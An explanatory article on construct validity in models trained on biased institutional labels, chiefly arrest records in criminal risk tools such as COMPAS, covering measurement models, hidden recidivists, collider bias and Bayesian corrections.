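# Construct Validity When Models Predict Human Traits from Biased Institutional Labels

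## What it means for a model to measure a trait

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a named trait. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability, but it applies equally to machine-learning models said to measure criminality, trustworthiness or people's preferences. Nobody can observe these traits directly, so the models are trained on records that an institution made for its own purposes, such as arrests, convictions or the choices of paid annotators. Such a model can be highly accurate whether it measures the trait or only reproduces the way the institution makes its records.

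In a hypothetical case, two music festivals, one in the north and one in the south, each draw 1,000 visitors, of whom 800 carry illegal drugs. Police search everyone at the northern gate and arrest 760 people. In the south they send a few patrols and arrest 10. A model that predicts arrest for every northern visitor and no southern visitor is correct for 1,750 of the 2,000 people, or 87.5%, while predicting that nobody gets arrested would be correct for 61.5%. Yet the model's output carries no information about who has drugs, because 80% of visitors carry them both among those it flags and among those it doesn't.

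Real systems can have the same structure. COMPAS, a tool in the US justice system, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that the COMPAS documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Any accuracy figure for such a tool therefore measures how well it predicts arrests.

### From trait to score

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "convicted" and "not convicted", often by giving each category a probability. A training label is the answer attached to each example a model learns from. An institutional label is a training label that an organisation recorded in the course of its work. A reward model learns from human judgments of AI answers to score how good an answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a language model, the kind of system behind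 chatbots, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A latent trait, or construct, is a property of people that researchers cannot observe and must infer from indicators. Eight links connect the trait to the final claim about it.

| Link | Criminality | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | A disposition to commit crimes | What a person prefers |
| Conduct | The offences a person commits | Reading two AI answers and reacting to them |
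| Institution's decision | Police arrest someone, or a court convicts | An annotator picks one answer under a company's instructions |
| Record | An entry in a police or court file | A stored row: answer A beat answer B |
| Dataset | The records that a researcher gathered | The comparisons that the company kept |
| Model | A classifier | A reward model |
| Score | A probability of "criminal" | A number for the quality of an answer |
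| Interpretation | "This person is a criminal" | "People prefer this answer" |

The model is trained only on the dataset, where a recorded outcome stands in for the conduct and the trait behind it. A recorded outcome used this way is called a proxy label. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives two examples: "arrested" as a proxy for crime, and the pain medication a doctor prescribes as a proxy for the patient's pain.

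Problems can arise before any data are collected, because the trait may have no fixed definition. "Criminality" might mean readiness to break any law, a tendency to violence, or a habit of living off crime. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from political science between the background concept, which covers all the meanings a word has, and the systematised concept, the one definition that researchers adopt for a study. Only the systematised concept is definite enough to check a measure against. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of how developers test AI systems, repeats scholars' long-standing complaint that computer science mostly fails to define its concepts clearly or to produce evidence that its tests measure them.

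### Measurement models, reliability and validity

A measurement model is a statistical model that links a latent trait to observed indicators. Jacobs and Wallach introduce the idea with height, where the mathematics is easy to see. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height *h* plus an error:

reading = *h* + error

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings converges on *h*. Now replace the ruler with the heights that people give on dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. The error then contains a fixed part, *b*, that depends on gender:

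reading = *h* + *b* + error

The mean now converges on *h* + *b*, and taking more readings does not remove *b*. When the reading is a training label, *b* is label bias, a systematic difference between the proxy label and what it stands for.

Collecting more data does not remove bias in the labels. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers who each find that a model performs worse for women. The first trained a smile detector on too few pictures of women, and it improves when she collects more. The second trained a model on human ratings of job candidates. He also collects more examples of women, but his model does not improve because the new ratings carry the same bias as the old ones.

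Random error lowers a measure's reliability, which is how consistent its results are when the trait has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose score from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching probably did not change that much. Systematic error threatens validity, which is whether the measure captures the right thing at all. A measure can be reliable without being valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how tests of language models fail, notes that a benchmark can return the same score every time while missing much of what it is supposed to cover. Similarly, if police stop the same people every week, arrest counts will be very reliable even if they are a poor measure of the trait they are meant to capture.

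Anyone who uses a proxy relies on a measurement model, even if no one writes it down. The simplest model sets the trait equal to the indicator. In Jacobs and Wallach's example, a researcher who uses income as socioeconomic status assumes that the two are the same quantity and that the income figures contain no error. An artist with a large fortune and a small income shows that the first assumption is false. Someone who trains a classifier on arrests and calls its output "criminality" makes the same two assumptions about arrests.

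### What held-out accuracy tests

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, a part of the dataset that they set aside during training. This is a sound test of whether the model has learned a pattern that carries over to new examples or has only memorised the old ones, but the new examples have labels from the same source. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, training selects a function *f* to minimise the average of a loss *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*), where *x* is the input, *y* is the label, and the loss grows with the distance between prediction and label. Held-out accuracy compares *f*(*x*) with *y* on new pairs, so neither calculation includes the trait or the conduct.

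With enough data, a good classifier of arrests approaches the true probability of arrest for people with features *x*. That probability has two sources:

P(arrest, given *x*) = P(arrest, given an offence and *x*) × P(offence, given *x*) + P(arrest, given no offence and *x*) × P(no offence, given *x*)

Nobody innocent was arrested at the festivals, so the second product is zero. The first product is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 in the north and 0.0125 × 0.80 = 0.01 in the south. The whole difference comes from policing. A model that outputs 0.76 and 0.01 is a perfect model of arrest at these festivals, and further testing against arrest records could not reveal that the rate of offending is the same at both. Finding that out would require information from outside the records, such as an anonymous survey of visitors.

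### The aspects of construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before machine learning. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to set out what test makers should establish before publishing a test. One usual method was to correlate the test with a criterion, an outcome everyone accepted as the thing of interest. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with cases where no such outcome exists. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and held that construct validation is necessary whenever no criterion is entirely adequate to define the quality being measured.

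One of their examples closely fits institutional labels. A psychologist wants to know whether counting dots in a drawing test indicates "compulsive rigidity", and checks the counts against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient does not count dots, yet the psychiatrist has rated him rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the man was rather easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, and that this decided the rating. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots. The rating is called the criterion only because the study's design gave it that role, and an arrest record or an annotator's click comes to be called "ground truth" in much the same way.

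A network of expected relations takes the place of the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl call it a nomological network, and it consists of the laws that tie the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence. For their imaginary test, Cronbach and Meehl supply a correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, higher scores among patients with anxiety, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims. Those last correlations would be larger if the test actually measured academic ambition.

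By the same reasoning, a model could become a better measure than its labels. The thermometer began as a substitute for the human sense of hot and cold, and people first trusted it because it agreed with that sense. They now trust it over touch because it proved more consistent between observers, it made physical regularities such as melting points sharper, and a theory of heat came to explain why it works. A classifier trained on arrest records could in principle become a better measure than those records, but only with comparable support from outside them.

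Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, gathered the different kinds of evidence under the single heading of construct validity and named two ways in which a measure fails. It can leave out part of the trait (construct underrepresentation), or it can let in something else (construct-irrelevant variance), as when a history test in difficult prose partly measures reading. He also brought in the social consequences of using a score. Jacobs and Wallach drew on Messick and others for a version aimed at computational systems, with seven aspects:

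- Face validity: the scores look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers the whole of the trait and nothing besides.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with other, independent measures of the same trait.
- Discriminant validity: the scores relate to measures of other traits only as far as the traits themselves are related.
- Predictive validity: the scores predict relevant outcomes that had no part in building the measure.
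- Hypothesis validity: the scores bear out substantive hypotheses about the trait.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using the scores, on individuals and on society, are acceptable in the light of the values at stake.

Testing predictive validity requires an outcome other than the label, so accuracy on held-out data does not establish it. An example from US health care, which Jacobs and Wallach take from Obermeyer and colleagues, shows why this matters. Health systems chose patients for extra care using models that predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that costly patients are the ones in need. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had incurred very different costs from white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients whom one model selected were Black, which is at odds with what is known about racial differences in health. Jacobs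 and Wallach count this as a threat to discriminant validity. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with similar predicted costs, the two groups' actual health differed, which is a threat to predictive validity even if the model forecast costs accurately.

### Does the trait have to exist?

Jacobs and Wallach, like Messick, treat validity as a matter of degree that depends on the evidence. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. On this account, a test is either valid or not, regardless of what anyone has shown about it.

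Messick places validity in the meaning people give to scores and the actions they base on them. Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, agrees and asks test users to write out the argument that leads from score to conclusion, then test each step. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, compares Kane's view with Borsboom's and finds that they disagree over whether the attribute must be real. Kane's approach does not require settling this in advance. Messick believed that many traits are real, but in a 1998 passage that Hathcoat quotes, he also allowed for "useful constructs having no counterpart in reality".

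Suppose shoplifting, tax fraud and assault have separate causes, and the word "criminality" only groups together people whom courts have convicted. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, no test of criminality would then be valid, even one that identified convicts without error, because there would be no single property to measure. Validity also requires that differences in the trait cause differences in the scores. A disposition to carry drugs may be real, but the festival model fails this condition because differences in that disposition do not produce its scores.

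Messick's position is less final. "Criminality" might still be usable as a convenient summary of several kinds of conduct, provided that the scores follow the pattern that summary implies and the evidence rules out rival explanations, such as differences in policing. Under Kane's approach, the answer depends on what the user claims. The claim "People with this score are arrested more often in this county within two years" requires a record of successful prediction but doesn't assume a trait, though a court that wants to act on the score must also defend that use. "This score shows how criminal he is" is a far stronger claim and requires stronger evidence.

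The two views therefore differ less in practice than in theory. As Hathcoat notes, a follower of Kane can adopt Borsboom's causal claim as the interpretation to defend, and would then have to show that the trait exists and causes the scores. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the word "valid" can apply when a useful predictor measures no trait. Borsboom would say it cannot, while Kane would apply it to the modest claim that the scores predict the outcome.

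Each position has a weakness. Borsboom's conditions are clear but hard to verify, because a statistical model that includes a latent trait and one that omits it can fit the data equally well. Borsboom and colleagues answer that research should study the process by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than correlations with other attributes. Critics complain that Messick's unified concept gives test makers little idea of where the evidence should begin and end. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, blames part of the confusion on the word "validity", which has to cover both what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified. He would treat these as separate questions with separate methods. The separation is useful for models that learn from institutional labels, because a forecast of arrests might help a police force plan its staffing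 even if it reveals nothing about anyone's character. A developer who says that a model detects criminals is making a claim about meaning, and under both Kane's and Borsboom's theories, success at forecasting the label is not enough to support that claim.

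## How arrests and other official records distort the trait they stand for

Several people make decisions between an offence and the label that a model learns to predict, and each decision changes who ends up in the data. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) describe this process as a funnel in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. All offending enters at the top, and some of it drops out at every stage on the way to prison. Developers take their labels from lower in the funnel, usually from arrests or convictions, but a claim about someone's criminality is about the offending at the top.

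### From an offence to a label

An offence can produce a label only if the police learn of it. For crimes with a victim, that usually depends on someone reporting them, and many go unreported. The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) asks people about crimes against them, including those they never reported. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), the police learned of 73% of robberies, 69% of aggravated assaults, 40% of simple assaults and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults.

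The police then have to find a suspect. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that law enforcement agencies cleared 47.4% of the violent crimes reported to them and 17.4% of the property crimes. Clearing a crime usually means arresting someone, but agencies also count some cases closed for other reasons, such as a victim's refusal to cooperate. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined crimes that police recorded in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. An arrest followed 24% of robberies, 24% of rapes and 50% of aggravated assaults.

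Multiplying the reporting rates by these arrest rates suggests that roughly 18% of robberies, 6% of rapes and 34% of aggravated assaults end in an arrest. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different years and places, and the survey's category of sexual offences is broader than the police's. Still, the training data for a model built on arrests for "violence" include a far larger share of the assaults than of the rapes.

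Most drug sales and drunk driving go unreported, so detection depends heavily on where officers are. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that police concentrated their resources in certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another study measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped. However, Neil and MacDonald found a strong relationship between where crime and arrests concentrate, so a high arrest count in an area can partly reflect more crime.

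Arrest records omit many offenders and include some innocent people. Officers who discover an offence may arrest the person, issue a fine or give a warning, and an informal warning may leave no record. Officers can also arrest the wrong person, and Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues cite evidence that wrongful arrests may make up a considerable share of arrests even for the most serious offences.

Prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges and which ones. When a defendant pleads guilty to a lesser charge in a plea bargain, the record shows the lesser offence. Conviction records include fewer people arrested by mistake than arrest records do, because a conviction requires a guilty verdict or plea. But they leave out guilty people whose cases were weak or whom prosecutors sent to a treatment programme instead. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023)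 documents racial disparities in charging, plea bargaining and sentencing. It also notes that agencies routinely publish detailed data on some decisions, such as detention before trial, but not on others, such as diversion and informal processing. Face classifiers trained on mugshots or photographs of convicts inherit the errors of all these stages.

The same process affects a model's inputs. Most risk assessment tools use a person's earlier arrests or convictions to predict the next one, and those records undercount past offending. A frequent offender may escape arrest for most of their crimes and still be more likely than an occasional offender to be arrested at least once.

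### A model of label errors

The arithmetic of the two music festivals can be written for any group *g*:

P(label = 1 in group *g*) = *d*<sub>g</sub> × *p*<sub>g</sub> + *f*<sub>g</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>)

Here *p* is the true rate of offending, *d* is the share of offenders who receive the label (the detection rate), and *f* is the share of non-offenders who receive it (the false-label rate).

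In an invented example, 10% of people in each of two groups, A and B, commit an offence during the year. Police arrest 20% of the offenders in A, 40% of those in B, and nobody who is innocent. The arrest rates are 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% in A and 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% in B. A model that gives members of A a score of 0.02 and members of B a score of 0.04 is perfectly calibrated for arrest, meaning that the share of people arrested at each score equals the score. It also rates B as twice as risky as A, although the two groups offend equally often.

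Such a model may still be useful within one group. If every offender in A has the same 20% chance of arrest, whatever their age or history, each person's probability of arrest is one fifth of their probability of offending, and the scores rank the members of A correctly. The error appears when someone compares a member of A with a member of B.

Arrests of innocent people distort arrest records most when offending is rare. Suppose police also arrested 1% of the innocent people in A, who make up 90% of its population. That would add 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9 percentage points to the arrest rate, raising it from 2% to 2.9%, and nearly a third of the people arrested would be innocent.

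The labels alone cannot reveal *p*, *d* and *f*. All three of these explanations produce the 4% arrest rate in group B:

| True rate *p* | Detection rate *d* | False-label rate *f* | Arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.2% | 4% |

There is one equation for the group but three unknowns. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the 4% but does not help to choose between the rows. Splitting the group by age or neighbourhood does not help either, because each subgroup has its own *p*, *d* and *f*. Choosing a row requires either an assumption or evidence from outside the arrest records.

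Zilka and colleagues used outside evidence to estimate how much this matters for four tools in current use. They calculated the scores the tools would give 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, based on their arrest records. They then matched Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. Within these matched groups, the tools scored Black people slightly higher, by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range.

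But people with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of offences. At the detection rates in the invented example, four arrests would correspond to about 20 offences in group A and 10 in group B. Zilka and colleagues used two national surveys to estimate real arrest rates by sex, age, race and type of offence. One survey asks people about their own drug use, drug dealing and drunk driving, and the other is the survey of crime victims described above. Black and Hispanic men who committed drug offences or drove drunk were more likely to be arrested than white men who did the same. The researchers divided arrests by arrest rates to estimate the total number of offences, then used that total to simulate the crimes missing from people's records. When they matched people on the completed records, the gap between Black and white scores grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 percentage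 points.

That estimate depends on honest survey answers and on assumptions about who committed the missing offences. It shows the likely size of the problem but cannot correct any individual's score. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed a large body of research on racial differences in how well arrests measure crime, and found that little of it tried to estimate how much bias those differences introduce into algorithms.

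### COMPAS and the hidden recidivists

In the best-known dispute about a risk assessment tool, both sides largely accepted arrest records as a measure of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had classed Black people as high risk more often than white people (a higher false positive rate). The tool's developer and other critics of the investigation replied that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest for both races. Several papers then proved that when rearrest rates differ between groups, a tool cannot in general have equal error rates and be equally calibrated across those groups.

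In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how these findings would change if some defendants had committed new crimes without being caught. They call these defendants hidden recidivists. If the gap between rearrest and reoffending differs between groups, the labels have what they call target variable bias.

Their method is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how many hidden recidivists it would take to overturn a result, rather than estimating how many there are. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that police arrest no innocent people and that all the hidden recidivists are white. They use α for the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists. In the notation above, with *f* equal to zero, α is *p* × (1 − *d*). It can also be read as the extra hidden offending among white defendants compared with Black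 defendants.

The effect of a hidden recidivist, someone who reoffended without being arrested, depends on that person's score. A high score is counted as a false alarm although it was a correct warning, and a low score is counted as correct although it was a miss. Nobody knows the hidden recidivists' scores, so the researchers calculate the best and worst cases.

An α of 0.12 would make the true reoffending rate of white defendants equal to the rearrest rate of Black defendants. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova found that the racial gaps in error rates would then be larger than the ones ProPublica reported, for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists across scores. In those cases, the gaps would exist without the difference in recidivism rates that was commonly used to explain them.

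Accuracy also becomes uncertain. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Measured against rearrest, COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for both races. For white defendants, the true AUC could be between 0.63 and 0.76 if α is 0.05, and between 0.51 and 0.84 if α is 0.12.

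The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is fragile too. In one standard test, an α of 0.04 could be enough to produce a statistically significant racial difference, depending on who the hidden recidivists were. At about 0.07, COMPAS would fail the test whoever they were. A different test compares the two races at each of the ten score levels. COMPAS would fail it with 20 hidden recidivists if all of them had a score of 8. That is a worst case, because level 8 already had the largest racial difference, but spreading them more evenly raised the number only to 30.

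Label bias can also make a sound tool look miscalibrated. The researchers used data from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission to build a tool that overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders. If 1,001 white offenders had reoffended without being caught, the tool would have been calibrated for reoffending. Those 1,001 would be 6.9% of all the white offenders who reoffended. These calculations show that an undercount of a few per cent could reverse the conclusion about either COMPAS or the Pennsylvania tool. Arrest data cannot rule out an undercount of that size, but the calculations do not establish that COMPAS is miscalibrated or that the Pennsylvania tool is sound.

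### Arrests for violent crime

Defenders of risk assessment often reply that the problem mainly affects drug and traffic offences, and that arrests for violent crime are a fairly unbiased measure. They give three reasons. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims say about their attackers in surveys. Earlier studies of violent crimes known to the police found that Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested. And officers have little discretion about whether to arrest someone for a serious violent crime.

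Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this defence on about 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 states, each with one victim and one offender whose race was recorded as Black or white. In every category, an arrest was more likely when the offender was white.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
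| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the difference in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

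The researchers suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data contain too little about cooperation to distinguish between these explanations. A regression that controlled for the circumstances of each crime was also inconclusive, because the estimated association between race and arrest changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which crimes were included.

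These results support part of the defence, since they show no sign that police arrest Black people for violent crimes at a higher rate than white people who commit the same crimes. If anything, a tool trained on rearrests in Tennessee would underestimate how often people from Memphis reoffend. But the chance of an arrest depends heavily on the city and the type of crime, so arrests are not a uniform measure of violence. Rape so rarely leads to an arrest that a tool trained on rearrests could rate sex offenders as safer than they are. The study covers only crimes that the police knew about.

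Researchers still dispute how far racial differences in arrest reflect differences in offending. The National Academies describe disparities in both arrests and offending, and cite research that attributes a substantial part of the difference between Black and white offending to neighbourhood conditions, poverty and exposure to high-risk peers. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. This claim is probably too strong for robbery and assault, because victims can describe offenders in surveys without involving the police. It is more plausible for drug possession, which has no victim to survey.

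### When rearrest is the outcome of interest

These tools can also be defended on the grounds that rearrest is worth predicting in its own right, even though arrests are not offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova acknowledge that it may be. One score that Zilka and colleagues studied is explicitly called "New Criminal Arrest". For a purpose such as planning police staffing, the label contains no error.

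Judges who set bail usually want to know whether a defendant will endanger the public, not whether the police will arrest the defendant again. A crime harms its victim whether or not the police make an arrest. In the invented example, a judge who detained people according to their risk of arrest would detain more members of group B only because the police watch them more closely. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses rearrest within two years as an acceptable outcome for a test on the COMPAS data, but calls even that choice debatable.

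### When more information makes predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that giving a model more information can worsen its predictions of a trait when the label is only a proxy for that trait. Developers commonly include every available feature because they assume that useful ones will improve the predictions and useless ones will do no harm.

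Let *Y* be the true outcome, such as reoffending, and *Y′* the proxy, such as rearrest. A simple model predicts *Y′* from a set of features *X*. A complex model predicts *Y′* from *X* and one more feature, *Z*. Write *W* for the adjustment that *Z* makes to a person's prediction, that is, the complex prediction minus the simple one. Among people with the same *X*, these adjustments average out to zero. It follows that, when error means the average squared distance from the true outcome,

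error of complex model − error of simple model = E[*W*²] − 2 × E[*W* × *Y*]

where E[ ] stands for an average over the population. The first term is positive whenever *Z* changes any predictions. The complex model can therefore be better only if its adjustments follow the true outcome closely enough for the second term to outweigh the first. If, among people with the same *X*, the adjustments are unrelated to *Y* or go in the wrong direction, the extra feature makes the predictions worse.

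The theorem is easier to apply when the complex prediction is linear in *Z*. In that case, *Z* should be left out if, among people with the same *X*, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs. The equation also shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a feature whose correlations have the same sign can still do harm if it is only weakly related to the true outcome. However, if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice to include more information holds.

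Differences in policing can easily cause a feature to correlate with future arrests and future crime with opposite signs. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. Suppose also that where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit. Because an offence is more likely to lead to arrest in the heavily policed neighbourhood, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer crimes and will probably commit fewer in future. Yet the heavier policing also makes that person more likely to be arrested again.

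The number of past arrests is a collider, a variable affected by two separate causes, in this case behaviour and policing. Comparing people with the same value of a collider creates a relationship between its causes even if they were unrelated to begin with. If two people have equal arrest records and one faced more policing, the other will, on average, have committed more offences.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues express this example as a set of equations in which every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, and set the other three links (policing to arrests, behaviour to arrests, and past to future behaviour) to 0.4, as they do. The equations then give these mean squared errors:

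| Model trained to predict future arrests | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Same average prediction for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding neighbourhood clearly improves a model's predictions of arrests, but the resulting model predicts behaviour less accurately than giving everyone the same score. A developer with only arrest data would see only the errors in predicting arrests, and would therefore choose the model that is worse at predicting behaviour.

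The researchers next used real records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and their complex model also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who actually reoffended, they simulated reoffending by giving each person a probability that depended on age, past arrests and district. They varied the effect of the district, which they call ρ. When ρ was negative, so that people arrested in heavily policed districts reoffended less than others of the same age and record, the simple model was better at identifying simulated offenders. When ρ was sufficiently positive, the complex model was better.

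The study shows that the right choice depends on ρ, but it cannot determine ρ's value. ρ compares individuals with the same number of arrests, and the collider effect pushes that comparison in the negative direction. Neil and MacDonald's finding that arrests concentrate where crime does might suggest a positive value, but it concerns places rather than individuals.

A health care study used a measure closer to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took a synthetic, privacy-protecting version of the patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied and trained two models to predict cost as a proxy for need. The complex model had 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending. The simple model left those out and had 128 predictors, nearly all of them shared with the complex model. The researchers counted how many of the patients each model selected for extra care had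 at least three chronic diseases in the following year. However many places the programme had, the simple model found more of these patients. It also selected more Black patients.

Past spending predicts future spending partly because it reflects access to care, which is a weak indicator of how ill people are. The measure of illness is also imperfect, because a patient must see a doctor before anyone records a chronic disease, but it is still much closer to need than cost is.

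### Repairing biased labels

The most direct fix is to replace the label. Obermeyer and colleagues found that predicting health instead of cost made the selection of patients more accurate and more equal. If measuring the true outcome for everyone would be too expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring it for a sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to show which features help. This works only if the sample resembles the people the model will score.

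*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of biased labels and missing data in experiments on seven datasets, including COMPAS. Some experiments removed part or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and others changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Removing people did less harm than is commonly believed. Biased labels could do far more, particularly when other features predicted group membership. The experiments treat the original labels as correct, so for COMPAS they measure the effect of the added bias, not of the bias already in the rearrest labels.

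Better labels for crime are hard to find. Studies that ask people about their own offending have mostly covered young people in particular places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, according to Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues. Convictions are not an independent measure either, because they normally follow arrests and so carry the same bias. A narrower target can sometimes help. For instance, a tool that predicts only violence between partners does not mix offences with very different arrest rates, although detection may still vary between places.

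*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) proposes studying both a tool's predictions and its effects on crime rates. Zilka and colleagues cite one study of such effects, in which Stevenson and Doleac found that crime and incarceration rates did not change when judges in Virginia adopted a risk assessment tool. It is unclear how much the judges considered the tool's recommendations, so the result is stronger evidence about the policy of adopting the tool than about its scores.

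Dropping a feature is easy, but deciding whether to drop it requires knowing the sign of a correlation involving the true outcome, which is unobserved. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the same model performs best each time. A more common practice is to remove features because they correlate with race. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson calls this practice superficial at best and counterproductive at worst. Her objection is compatible with the theorem, which supports removing a feature only when including it worsens predictions of the true outcome, regardless of the feature's correlation with race.

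Developers can also force a model to treat groups alike, for example by requiring equal error rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object to the common view that such fairness constraints sacrifice accuracy and therefore public safety, because these losses are measured against rearrest. If rearrest is distorted, a constraint may bring predictions closer to actual offending while appearing to make them worse. This happens in the invented example, where giving groups A and B equal scores reduces accuracy for arrests and improves it for offences. But the same arrest rates would arise if B offended twice as often as A and the police caught 20% of offenders in each group. Equal scores would then move predictions further from actual offending. Like dropping a feature, this repair depends on knowing where the bias lies.

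*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes writing such assumptions into a measurement model that treats the true outcome as a latent quantity. Some of the numbers in the model's equations can be estimated from the data, but others, like *d* in the error model, cannot. For these, the researcher has to supply a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is known about a quantity before looking at the data. The less certain the researcher is, the wider the prior, and this uncertainty carries over into the predictions.

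They applied this to the policing example of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, and the resulting model predicted behaviour better than either the simple or the complex model, and almost as well as one trained on the true outcome. Its errors were not correlated with neighbourhood, whereas those of both earlier models were, so dropping the feature had not removed the bias even when it improved accuracy. But they had centred their priors on the correct values, which they knew because the data were simulated. When they centred them on wrong values instead, accuracy fell, and a wrong value for the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour brought back the systematic errors.

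A second example uses real data on diabetes. A national health survey records whether doctors have diagnosed each person and also measures blood sugar, which reveals cases that doctors have missed. Earlier research estimated that 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance, so doctors detect about 71% of cases among the uninsured and 84% among the insured. If a model predicted a 7.1% chance of a diagnosis for an uninsured person and 8.4% for an insured person, both would have a 10% chance of having the disease, provided that doctors never diagnose diabetes by mistake and that these detection rates apply to both people.

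The full model, which is more flexible, gives each person a latent severity of illness and assumes that uninsured people must be sicker than insured people before they receive a diagnosis. Mikhaeil and colleagues trained it on diagnoses alone and checked its predictions against the blood tests. They were well calibrated for both groups, whereas ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, especially for uninsured people when insurance status was a feature. The correction requires data on group membership, and when the groups are races, using that data may conflict with laws against treating people differently by race.

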